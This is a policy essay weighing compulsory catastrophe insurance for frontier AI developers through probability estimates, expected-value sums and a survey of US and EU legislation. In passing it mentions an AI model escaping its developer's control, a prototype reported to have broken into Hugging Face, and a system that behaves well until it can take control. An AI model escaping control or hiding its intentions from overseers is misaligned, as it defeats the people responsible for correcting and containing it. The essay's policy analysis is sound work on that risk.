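| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can buy cover, and insurers teach them nothing useful about safety |
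| No effect | 20% | Companies insure themselves, pay whatever the cover costs, or compete without it |

McCluskey was unsure whether the most likely result, a leaky ban, would make anyone safer. It would give safety researchers one to five more years, but it would also make a reckless developer more likely to build the first very powerful systems.

He counted trouble with China as part of the leaky ban. China might see the rule as an attempt to keep it out of the AI revolution, which would put more pressure on it to blockade Taiwan. The resulting chip shortage would delay AI by about a year, but he called that a high-risk way to gain time.

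In the hoped-for outcome, insurers at first want more than $10 billion to cover the most reputable laboratories. A year later they sell one policy for $5 billion, and six months after that they sell several for $3 billion. These prices make sense only near the top of his range of cover, since nobody would pay $10 billion for $10 billion of cover. On a $100 billion policy, a $3 billion premium would mean the insurer put the chance of a full payout at no more than 3%. The price could have fallen because the laboratories had become safer, because insurers had learned the danger was smaller than they feared, or because insurers had started to undercut one another.

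### What the final 5% could mean

McCluskey concluded that the policy had a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit. He didn't explain how he got that number from the scenarios, or say whether he was also assuming an international agreement.

Suppose instead that 5% is the chance of success starting from a world with no agreement. If only the hoped-for outcome counts as an important benefit, the chance of an agreement must be 50%, because half of 10% is 5%. If the oligopoly counts too, the chance only has to be 25%. McCluskey thought an oligopoly would make the world slightly safer by stopping a few reckless companies and slowing the race between the leaders, so whether it counts depends on how large a benefit must be to qualify as important.

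A 50% chance of an agreement doesn't fit well with the rest of his essay. He thought an insurance requirement would be a little harder to put into practice than a direct pause or ban, and few people in 2023 would have given a worldwide pause better than even odds. The lower figure is easier to believe, but even that figure could be too high. If one in five leaky bans helped, they would add 11 percentage points to the 20% for the hoped-for outcome and the oligopoly, and the implied chance of an agreement would fall to 16%.

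If the 5% does assume an agreement, half of the hoped-for cases must bring no important benefit. That is odd, because in McCluskey's description many people in the industry end up agreeing that the requirement reduced some important risks. They could be mistaken, or the risks could be important but have little to do with extinction. The policy's overall chance of success would also be much lower than 5%. If the chance of an agreement were one in ten, the overall chance would be 0.5%.

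On either reading, the 5% includes only the good results and doesn't subtract the chance that a ban with gaps lets someone reckless take the lead.

### An estimate in four steps

Another way to estimate the chance of success is to list what has to go right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments enact a serious insurance requirement. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they enforce it against the developers that matter. If they enforce it, there is a 60% chance that dangerous systems cause near misses from which people can learn, and then a 60% chance that insurers are competent enough to act on what they learn. The chance of all four is

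0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054, or 5.4%

McCluskey did not do this calculation, and the numbers in it are invented to give a result close to his. Without the first step, the result is 18%, close to the 20% he gave to the hoped-for outcome and the oligopoly combined.

Small disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the result. Someone whose estimates are ten percentage points higher at every step gets 11.8%, and someone whose estimates are ten points lower gets 2%. The result also depends on how finely the steps are divided, even when the facts about insurers stay the same. A competent insurer needs skilled staff, access to the developer's systems and the freedom to refuse cover. Someone who gave each of these an 80% chance would get 51% for the last step instead of 60%.

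A more serious problem is that the steps affect one another. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI accidents become frequent and frightening enough to alarm governments. Governments would then be more likely to pass the law and enforce it. The same accidents would also be the near misses in the third step and give insurers data for the fourth.

| Step | If governments are alarmed (25%) | If they are not (75%) | Average |
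|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Enforcement | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Informative near misses | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Competent insurers | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| All four | 58% | 1% | 15% |

The average probability of each step is the same as in the original calculation, but the chance that every step succeeds is 15%, almost three times as high. The mistake was to use 50% for enforcement after assuming that the law had passed. A country that has passed the law is probably alarmed, so the probability of enforcement should be 70% in this example. The probabilities of the later steps need the same correction.

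The steps can also work against each other, because a weak law is easier to pass than a strict one. Suppose the 30% chance of enactment is made up of a 25% chance of a law so full of exemptions that it changes nothing and a 5% chance of a strict law that governments are certain to enforce. The chance of success is then 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.8%.

Multiplying the steps also leaves out other ways the policy could help. The original calculation gives a 15% chance of an enforced requirement, but 9.6 of those 15 percentage points are cases where a later step fails, involving either near misses or insurers. Even then, an incompetent insurer might charge so much that laboratories postponed their largest training runs. If one in four of those failures led to a useful delay, the total probability would rise from 5.4% to 7.8%.

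The calculation does not give a reliable number. It is more useful for showing what evidence would change the estimate, and there is now some evidence on the first two steps.

### What American states have passed

No law in force appears to require a frontier developer to insure against catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares laws and bills in several American states with European rules and the industry's own commitments. California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, in 2026. All three make large developers publish a safety plan, assess the risk of catastrophe, take steps to reduce it and report serious incidents. Compulsory insurance isn't among the common duties that CSIS describes.

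Strict requirements for AI developers have often failed to become law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. Legislators in New York and California also considered making developers hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea, though Illinois kept it. An insurance policy covering $10 billion of damage would cost far more than an outside evaluation, so developers would presumably fight an insurance requirement harder.

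The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), S.B. 3444, which OpenAI backed, would instead shield a developer from liability for a catastrophe if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. Publishing a protocol costs little, and a developer that qualified would have almost no liability for catastrophes left to insure.

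Judges could strengthen liability without waiting for legislators. Weil told AXRP that courts could treat the training of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, without departing radically from existing law. But he didn't expect them to do so unless somebody persuaded them that the danger was real. Even then, only a legislature could require every developer to buy insurance before training.

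### What Congress might pass

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The midterm elections in November made such a law more likely. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump can veto a bill, and in September he suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override a veto.

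Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main measures as internal and external safety audits.

Some bills would strengthen liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective products. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would also make it easier to sue developers.

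Product liability may do little about the most dangerous systems. Weil points out that in American law the victim of a badly designed product usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The victim can't show this if nobody knows how to build a safe version of the system.

The bill that has attracted the most attention, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations as inspectors to judge whether the largest developers were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to the comparison a strictly liable developer would have to make. An inspector could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

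These inspectors could provide the cautious second opinion that McCluskey wanted from insurers. An inspector that misjudged a system would lose its licence, which is a smaller penalty than the $10 billion an insurer might have to pay. But an inspector would have to consider every catastrophic risk in the bill, including a model escaping its developer's control, while an insurer cares only about harm for which someone could still claim compensation. The inspectors' reports might also give insurers some of the information they lack.

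Anthropic has shown legislators a competing draft, which also relies on tests and outside evaluators. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions ideas as drastic as mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. Public concern about AI may therefore not lead to an insurance requirement, because politicians have many other policies to choose from.

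A federal law might also limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would leave states more room to require insurance.

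### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, even if they weren't at fault. Inside Privacy reports that victims will also be able to claim for psychological harm. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and member states had until 9 December to write it into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of them had published draft laws in June.

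The directive makes manufacturers liable but doesn't require them to carry insurance. Victims must also prove that the product was defective, although new presumptions make this easier. CSIS doubts that much will change, because the original 1985 directive led to few cases and fewer successful claims. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but formally withdrew it in July 2025.

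Given this record, 30% seems high for the first step if that step means the worldwide agreement that McCluskey's scenarios assume. It is easier to defend if a requirement in one or two American states is enough. Thirty states will soon have Democratic governors, and Democrats have generally been keener on regulating AI. Weil thinks that even one state adopting his rules on damages would be valuable. But a requirement in one state would be harder to enforce against the developers that matter, so raising the estimate for the first step should also mean lowering the estimate for the second.

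### Which developers would need a policy

Governments can enforce rules against large domestic companies when they want to. CNA reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. It is harder to write a rule that covers every dangerous developer but exempts harmless software.

McCluskey expected clever startups to find ways around any definition of risky AI, as Uber and Airbnb did with the laws that once restricted taxis and hotels. Those companies built businesses that did much the same work as taxis and hotels without meeting the legal definition of either.

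Most American bills define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, usually more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above that threshold and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union applies its strictest duties starting at 10^25, and its AI Office can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

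Small models may become dangerous too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, although the work leading up to it probably cost much more. An early version of New York's law covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but the final version did not. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds as technology changes, but doesn't mention lowering them.

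Tests based on a company's size can also miss developers that have plenty of money but little revenue. California's law applies its main duties only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, so a laboratory with $10 billion from investors and nothing to sell would be exempt from them. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because its definition of a large developer requires both revenue and spending above a set amount. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem. It covers developers of very large models if they have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An insurance requirement would need a similar rule, since a company with no revenue is also less likely to be able to pay for an accident.

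Weil's plan, in which the required cover rises with a system's dangerous capabilities, is more flexible than a fixed threshold. But the regulator would have to know that a system existed to set the amount, and a startup that thought its software was harmless might never apply.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and modify it. McCluskey worried that copies of a leading model might be more dangerous than the original because they attract more reckless tinkerers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would make the original developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any modified version for five years after release. If that developer also had to insure, its insurer would have to price the risk from five years of modifications by strangers, which it could neither inspect nor refuse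 to cover. Many insurers would probably decline to insure such developers, so the requirement might amount to a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models.

The same bill shows how easily a liability law can interfere with insurance. To stop developers from pushing their liability onto customers, it cancels any contract that requires someone else to cover a developer's liability under the Act. Read literally, this clause would also cancel insurance policies. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

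### Governments and harm that nobody can sue over

A private developer that ignored the requirement would at least be breaking the law. But governments usually can't be sued without their consent, and Weil expects many legislators to exempt them from AI liability too. The FRONTIER Act, for example, excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Weil adds that even if governments gave up their immunity, liability would have little effect on officials, because they respond more to political pressure than to costs that taxpayers bear.

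If governments took over the leading laboratories as AI became more powerful, an insurance requirement could stop applying just when the systems were most dangerous. Weil thinks governments' use of AI will need other safeguards, such as systems designed to obey the law whoever gives the orders.

Weil also describes harm that courts can't easily trace to anyone. If AI systems spread false stories before an election, voters are unlikely to win a lawsuit against the developer. A leading laboratory might also publish details of how it trained a model, which would help slower rivals catch up and push the leaders to take less care. Weil thinks holding the first laboratory liable for what the others did next would be neither practical nor fair. Its insurer would therefore have no reason to discourage it from publishing, even though the faster race might increase the risk of extinction more than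 any single accident.

### Developers in other countries

Weil expects some AI development to move to another country if liability becomes expensive in one. A developer abroad would still be liable for harm it did in the stricter country, but the victims might have trouble collecting. Suppose a foreign developer does $1 billion of damage in the United States and owns $10 million of property there. The victims could win the full amount in court but collect only 1% of it, unless the developer's own country agreed to enforce the judgment. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments.

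The AI LEAD Act has a more modest remedy. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would require foreign developers to register an agent in the United States. Victims would then know where to send legal papers, but the agent wouldn't need to have any money.

An insurance requirement could do more. If a foreign developer needed $1 billion of cover from an approved insurer to sell its system in the United States, the victims in the example could collect everything. Shipping already has a similar requirement. CSIS reports that an oil tanker needs liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Most tankers then stopped carrying it, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

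But a tanker has to enter a port to earn money, whereas a developer can train a dangerous system without selling it to anyone. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was never meant for sale. A country could keep uninsured foreign products off its market and still have no control over what foreign laboratories did.

It would also have to decide which foreign insurers to trust. Some could never pay a large claim, as McCluskey feared. An insurer backed by a government could pay but might still fail to make developers careful. In March 2026, Chinese ministries issued guidelines that encourage insurers to support AI and other priority technologies, and CSIS interprets the policy as a way to speed up adoption. A state insurer charged with speeding up adoption would have a reason to sell cheap cover to a developer that a private insurer would turn away.

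Weil told AXRP that a ban on advanced systems would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide and that liability would be much easier, but McCluskey thought an insurance requirement would be slightly harder to enforce worldwide than a ban. They may disagree partly because liability can do some good wherever a developer has customers or property, while a ban fails if one capable laboratory ignores it. McCluskey was thinking about the risks that worried him most, and for those an uninsured laboratory anywhere would be a problem.

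Eliezer Yudkowsky set the same condition for Hanson's rule. If it were enforced worldwide, he wrote, "I could see it actually helping," according to a note that Hanson added to *Foom Liability*. That is notable because Yudkowsky is so pessimistic about AI, but he gave no probability. His remark was also about the whole rule, including strict liability and extra damages for near misses, enforced worldwide, so it doesn't support an insurance requirement alone or one that covers only some countries.

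A requirement that covers most developers may provide only a small share of the benefit of covering all of them. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth, in a country without the requirement, has a 2% chance. The total risk is about 2.4%. If insurance halved the risk at the first four, the total would fall only to about 2.2%. If the requirement also drove enough money and talent to the fifth developer to raise its risk from 2% to 2.2%, the total would return to about 2.4%.

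## When a small chance of success justifies the policy

A policy that will probably fail can still be worth adopting, just as a cheap treatment with a 5% chance of curing a fatal disease can be worth taking. In 2023, Peter McCluskey gave an insurance requirement a 5% chance of an important safety benefit and wrote, "Given how precarious our position looks, that seems like a great deal." He didn't say how large the benefit would be, what the policy would cost, or how much harm it might do.

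### The sum behind "a great deal"

One way to fill in the missing steps is to calculate the policy's expected value:

Net value = (p × r × V) − C − (q × a × V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the policy works |
| r | How much it lowers the chance of extinction if it works |
| V | Value of what extinction would destroy |
| C | Cost of the policy |
| q | Chance that the policy backfires |
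| a | How much it raises the chance of extinction if it backfires |

Suppose an important benefit means lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage point, for example from 5% to 4.9%. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, V is $80,000 trillion. If the policy cost nothing and never backfired, its value would be

0.05 × 0.001 × $80,000 trillion = $4 trillion

On average, each person's chance of dying would fall by one in 20,000, which is worth $500 at the American figure of $10 million per life. The worldwide total would be $4 trillion, nearly 4% of what the world produced in 2023. If the world average value per life were a tenth of the American figure, the total would be $400 billion. Either amount would easily justify the policy if it cost a few billion dollars and did no harm.

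### When a leaky ban cancels the gain

McCluskey gave a 55% chance that the policy would turn into a leaky ban, in which the big laboratories wait while startups outside the rule build powerful systems. That is eleven times the chance of an important benefit. A leaky ban would therefore cancel the whole $4 trillion if it raised the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, one eleventh of the reduction in the beneficial case.

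That comparison may be unfair to the policy. The 55% figure is conditional on countries having already agreed to impose liability, but the 5% figure may not be. McCluskey gave his hoped-for outcome a 10% chance if such an agreement is in place, and using that figure instead of 5% doubles the expected gain.

| What counts as a benefit | Chance | Expected gain | Added risk from a leaky ban that would cancel it |
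|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever McCluskey meant by his final 5% | 5% | $4 trillion | 0.009 points |
| The hoped-for outcome, given an agreement | 10% | $8 trillion | 0.018 points |
| The hoped-for outcome or an oligopoly, given an agreement | 20% | $16 trillion | 0.036 points |

The last row is generous, because McCluskey expected an oligopoly to make the world only slightly safer.

Even 0.018 percentage points is a very small increase. If a careful developer's system would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and a reckless developer's a 5% chance, the policy would add that much risk by raising the reckless developer's chance of finishing first by about 0.45 percentage points. A rule that stops large laboratories but misses startups could easily do that.

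But a leaky ban would also give safety researchers one to five more years. If their work cut a 2% risk by a hundredth of its size, the chance of extinction would fall by 0.02 percentage points, slightly more than enough to offset the risk from the reckless developer. McCluskey said it was unclear whether a leaky ban would help or hurt overall, and his verdict depends more on that than on the 5%.

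### The cost of waiting

Premiums are a smaller cost than they look, because part of the money eventually goes to victims. Reti and Weil assumed that investors in catastrophe bonds would want 10% to 14% a year for a risk expected to cost them 2% a year. At those rates, $10 billion of cover for each of five developers would cost $5 billion to $7 billion a year, including $1 billion for expected damage. The rest would mainly reward investors for taking an uncertain risk. Even over a decade, that is small compared with an expected gain of $8 trillion.

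Delay could cost far more. McCluskey's leaky ban and hoped-for outcome together imply an average delay of eight months to three years. If advanced AI would add 1% to world output, or about $1 trillion a year, the delay would cost roughly $700 billion to $3 trillion. At 5%, it would cost $3.4 trillion to $15 trillion, and the policy might not be worth having even if it never backfired.

### Does insurance pass Hanson's test?

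Robin Hanson wanted a policy that people could support without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. His test in *Foom Liability* is whether a policy brings large benefits if the risk is high and imposes low costs if the risk is low.

Suppose AI has either a 10% or a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and nobody knows which. An insurance requirement would cost $50 billion and have a 5% chance of reducing the risk by a hundredth. If the risk is 10%, the expected benefit is $4 trillion. If the risk is 0.01%, the expected benefit is only $4 billion, so the policy loses $46 billion. Someone who thinks the higher figure has just over a 1% chance of being right should support the policy.

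Liability without insurance does well on the second half of the test, because developers whose systems never hurt anyone never pay damages. An insurance requirement makes developers pay before anyone knows whether their systems are safe. That cost stays low only if insurers can recognise a safe system and have enough money to cover it. The specialist policies on sale today cover at most $50 million. A $10 billion requirement would therefore act as a ban for any developer that couldn't insure itself, even if AI turned out to be harmless.

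The policy also does worse on the first half of the test than the example suggests. Insurers might get no warning about a system that behaved well until it could take control, so premiums could be low for the most dangerous system.

A requirement that started at the amount of coverage insurers can sell and rose as the market grew would come closer to passing. It would cost little if AI was safe, but it would do little to reduce the risk in its first years, which could be a serious weakness if the danger arrived soon.

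### What governments should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying over the next decade in an AI disaster, engineered pandemic or nuclear war that kills at least 5 billion people. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley think a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, in case the benefits come only at the end of the decade,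 which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. On less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Their 0.1 point is already an average over success and failure. They mean that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of 1,000 possible versions of the coming decade. A policy with only a 5% chance of achieving a 0.1-point reduction is worth a twentieth as much, or $32 billion. To match the package, an insurance requirement with a 5% chance of success would have to lower the risk by two percentage points when it worked.

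The $32 billion counts only American lives. It might still exceed the cost of running the scheme, but it is less than a hundredth of the $4 trillion, so a long delay could easily cost the United States more than $32 billion. The country might still be right to adopt the policy, since other countries would benefit too and might share the cost.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) compares AI with the coronavirus pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of their national income to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people who caught it or might have caught it, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. In Jones's model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income on reducing AI risk every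 year for a decade, even if nobody cares about future generations.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Ten years of such spending would total about $134,000 per person. In the model, it lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to count a decade of spending as one year's.

Jones's results still help show when spending isn't worthwhile. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is very small or the money does little to reduce it. In his main example, the best amount also falls to zero if the money is one-fifth as effective. A policy with a 5% chance of working has one-twentieth the expected effect of one that is certain to work, so it is worthwhile only if it costs little.

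Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also supports heavy spending. It concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction, even using the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of the danger, which is one of the lowest among AI experts. But that figure assumes the spending removes the risk completely and society still gets very rapid growth from AI, while an insurance requirement offers a small chance of removing part of the risk.

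### Is this a bet on a tiny probability?

Multiplying almost any probability of success by $80,000 trillion gives a large expected benefit. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In it, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a fortune so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Most people conclude that they should keep the wallet and that something is wrong with the reasoning.

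The legal scholar Richard Posner suspected that when a risk is extremely small, the amount people will pay to avoid it falls faster than its probability, and might reach zero. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about whether a court should stop an experiment that might destroy the Earth, argues that lives should not be valued this way, because a life is worth the same however likely the person is to lose it.

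The article's own method of counting future lives shows why Posner's view is tempting. The article multiplies $129,000 for each year of a person's life by 6 billion people and by the number of years the Earth has left. If the Earth has a billion years left, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of destroying it has an expected cost of $774 million. A court that used this method might have to stop any experiment that a lawyer could imagine causing a disaster.

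McCluskey's 5% is nowhere near that small. People buy fire insurance against much less likely events. Even the combined chance in the first calculation, one in 20,000 per person, is of a size familiar to safety regulators. Shulman and Thornley note that studies of what people will pay for safety often use risk reductions of around one in 10,000. The first calculation also counts only people alive today, not future generations.

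But the policy could become a bet on a tiny probability if it reduced the risk by only a minute amount. Suppose it had a 5% chance of lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That would be worth $4 million to the people alive today, barely enough to cover the cost of the hearings. If we counted a million future people for every living one, it would be worth $4 trillion again. Nobody could measure an effect this small or tell whether the policy had made extinction slightly more or less likely.

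The most doubtful figure is therefore r, the reduction in risk if the policy works. McCluskey never estimated it, and the 0.1 percentage point used here is invented. A reader could accept his 5% chance of success and still think r is a thousand times smaller. The $4 trillion would then be $4 billion, less than the five developers' yearly premiums.

A developer could exploit a rule that ignores every risk below some threshold. If the threshold were one in a million, the developer could split a project with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster into 2,000 releases, each with a risk of about one in 2 million.

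Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what living citizens would pay to protect themselves. They think a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to impose extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk, for example by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care, and that voters would remove it. On this approach, an insurance requirement must be worth its cost to people alive now, which it might be if it reduces the risk by anywhere near 0.1 percentage points.

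### Would a pause be a better deal?

Even if insurance is better than nothing, the same effort might do more good if it went into a different policy. McCluskey compared insurance with a pause or a ban on advanced AI. He thought whoever had to pay for accidents would study the risks more carefully than politicians, officials or committees of industry representatives. He also thought liability was less likely than a ban to protect established companies, permanently stop a good technology, or get caught up in America's culture wars.

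His scenarios weaken this case. He gave a 60% chance to outcomes he called bans, permanent or leaky, and another 10% to an oligopoly, which protects established companies. He also expected an insurance requirement to be a little harder to put into practice than a pause or a ban, so he couldn't prefer it for being easier. His best argument is that insurers would judge the danger. An insurer can approve a system once it has good evidence that the system is safe, and it loses money if it is wrong.

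A pause also does worse if AI turns out to be safe. In the earlier example, the risk of extinction was either 10% or 0.01%. Suppose a one-year pause would cost $2 trillion and have a 5% chance of reducing that risk by a tenth.

| Policy | Net value if the risk is 10% | Net value if the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance requirement | Gain of $3.95 trillion | Loss of $46 billion |
| One-year pause | Gain of $38 trillion | Loss of $1.96 trillion |

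Insurance does better on Hanson's test because it loses much less if AI is safe. But for anyone who thinks the higher risk has more than about a 5% chance of being right, the pause has the higher expected value. These figures are invented, but they show how someone can agree that insurance is a great deal and still campaign for a pause.

McCluskey plainly saw a permanent ban as a failure, but it has a high value in the expected-value sum. If AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction, his 5% chance of a permanent ban would be worth $40 trillion, far more than his hoped-for outcome. This is because the sum leaves out everything AI might do for people if it doesn't kill them. Jones cites his own earlier finding that if AI also helped people live longer, it could be worth taking fairly large risks to get it.

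Some proposals would limit the pace of AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may create in a month, for example at 1%, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models such limits. In one scenario, they lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, and reduce the services AI would have provided over five years by 13%. The scenario takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so it shows how such limits could work but is weak evidence of how well they would.

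A 1% monthly limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month for five years would have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. Enforcing the limit would require someone to measure the risk, which is the same problem that makes AI insurance hard to price. The advantage over insurance is that the assessors would have to consider extinction, which an insurer has no financial reason to do.

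### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

Two 2024 articles disagreed about whether governments should rely mainly on liability or on rules that apply before an accident. The first, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave liability a supporting role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought liability could fill the gap until governments regulated AI properly, and then strengthen the regulations. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

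One of their reasons is that victims have to trace the harm to a developer. Someone whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI system. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they think an enormous bill would be unfair. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent.

Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece, with other policies filling its gaps, because it deals directly with the main problem, external harm. A regulator can require known safety practices but cannot easily make companies look for new ones. That matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Weil says no rules could guarantee safety except a worldwide ban on AI systems above some level of capability.

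This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of precautions, but a weaker one against licensing. A regulator that doesn't know how to make a system safe can still refuse to approve it, just as Weil would want a cautious insurer to refuse to cover it. He admits that an insurance requirement is something of a hybrid between liability and regulation. The practical difference is that an insurer risks its own money, while a regulator can take extinction into account.

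The two sides also disagree about strict liability, which can discourage projects whose benefits go mostly to other people. In 2026 Ramakrishnan gave the example of publishing a model that finds weaknesses in software, which criminals could use to attack computers and defenders could use to repair them. Suppose the model would save defenders $300 million, help criminals do $100 million of damage, and earn its developer $50 million. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million and would not publish, although publishing would leave society $250 million better off. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. A subsidy of more than $50 million would make publishing profitable for this developer, but the government would first have to identify which projects deserved the money.

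Weil also rejects Trout's use of the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI insurance. The act caps the nuclear industry's liability, which Weil says may be reasonable because regulators know how to make a power plant safe. They don't yet know how to make AI safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents. A cap makes little difference in the case of extinction, since nobody would be left to collect any compensation.

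By 2026 Ramakrishnan had become more critical of relying on liability alone. He called it "in certain respects perverse", because it can make developers reluctant to test their own systems. He thinks government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks. This is the strongest reason to put regulation first. A badly designed insurance requirement would make developers even more reluctant to test if worrying results raised their premiums and nobody required them to run the tests.

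### Whether the policies compete

Both sides accept a mix of policies. Weil accepts that governments may need to regulate published models directly and help developers protect themselves from foreign spies. Van der Merwe and his co-authors would keep liability even under strict regulation, because it gives companies a reason to obey rules that inspectors can't easily enforce and to do more than the rules require.

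The policies can also make each other work better. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary safety standards have legal force in the United States, because courts look at reasonable practice when deciding whether a company was negligent. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects transparency rules to make liability more efficient. Insurers could also use the disclosures required by those rules to set prices. In the earlier four-step estimate, insurers had a 60% chance of being competent enough to act on what they learned. If compulsory audits raised that to 90%, the overall chance of success would rise from 5.4% to 8.1%.

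Whether a small chance of success justifies the policy depends on the quality of the audits. Ramakrishnan warns that former employees of the leading laboratories founded many of the organisations that test AI systems independently, and may still own shares in those laboratories. The testers also depend on the developers for access to the systems. These ties could bias the testers' reports and mislead an insurer that relied on them, so the law would have to guarantee access and deal with conflicts of interest.

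Insurance and regulation sometimes overlap. If an inspector has already blocked a dangerous system, an insurer's refusal to cover it adds nothing. In other cases, only one of them is much use. Trout and colleagues say insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, and that insurance cannot replace law enforcement.

Liability and regulation compete directly when legislators offer companies immunity from lawsuits in return for obeying regulations. Van der Merwe and his co-authors accept that this might help balance innovation and safety, but warn that companies would have less reason to do more than the rules require. Companies would also have little liability left to insure, as under the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, so requiring insurance would achieve little.

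Competition for votes may matter more. Suppose a bill requiring audits has a 40% chance of passing, and adding an insurance requirement would reduce that to 35%. The combined bill is the better choice only if insurance would add at least a seventh as much safety as the audits. If adding insurance would cut the bill's chances to 20%, it would have to add at least as much safety as the audits.
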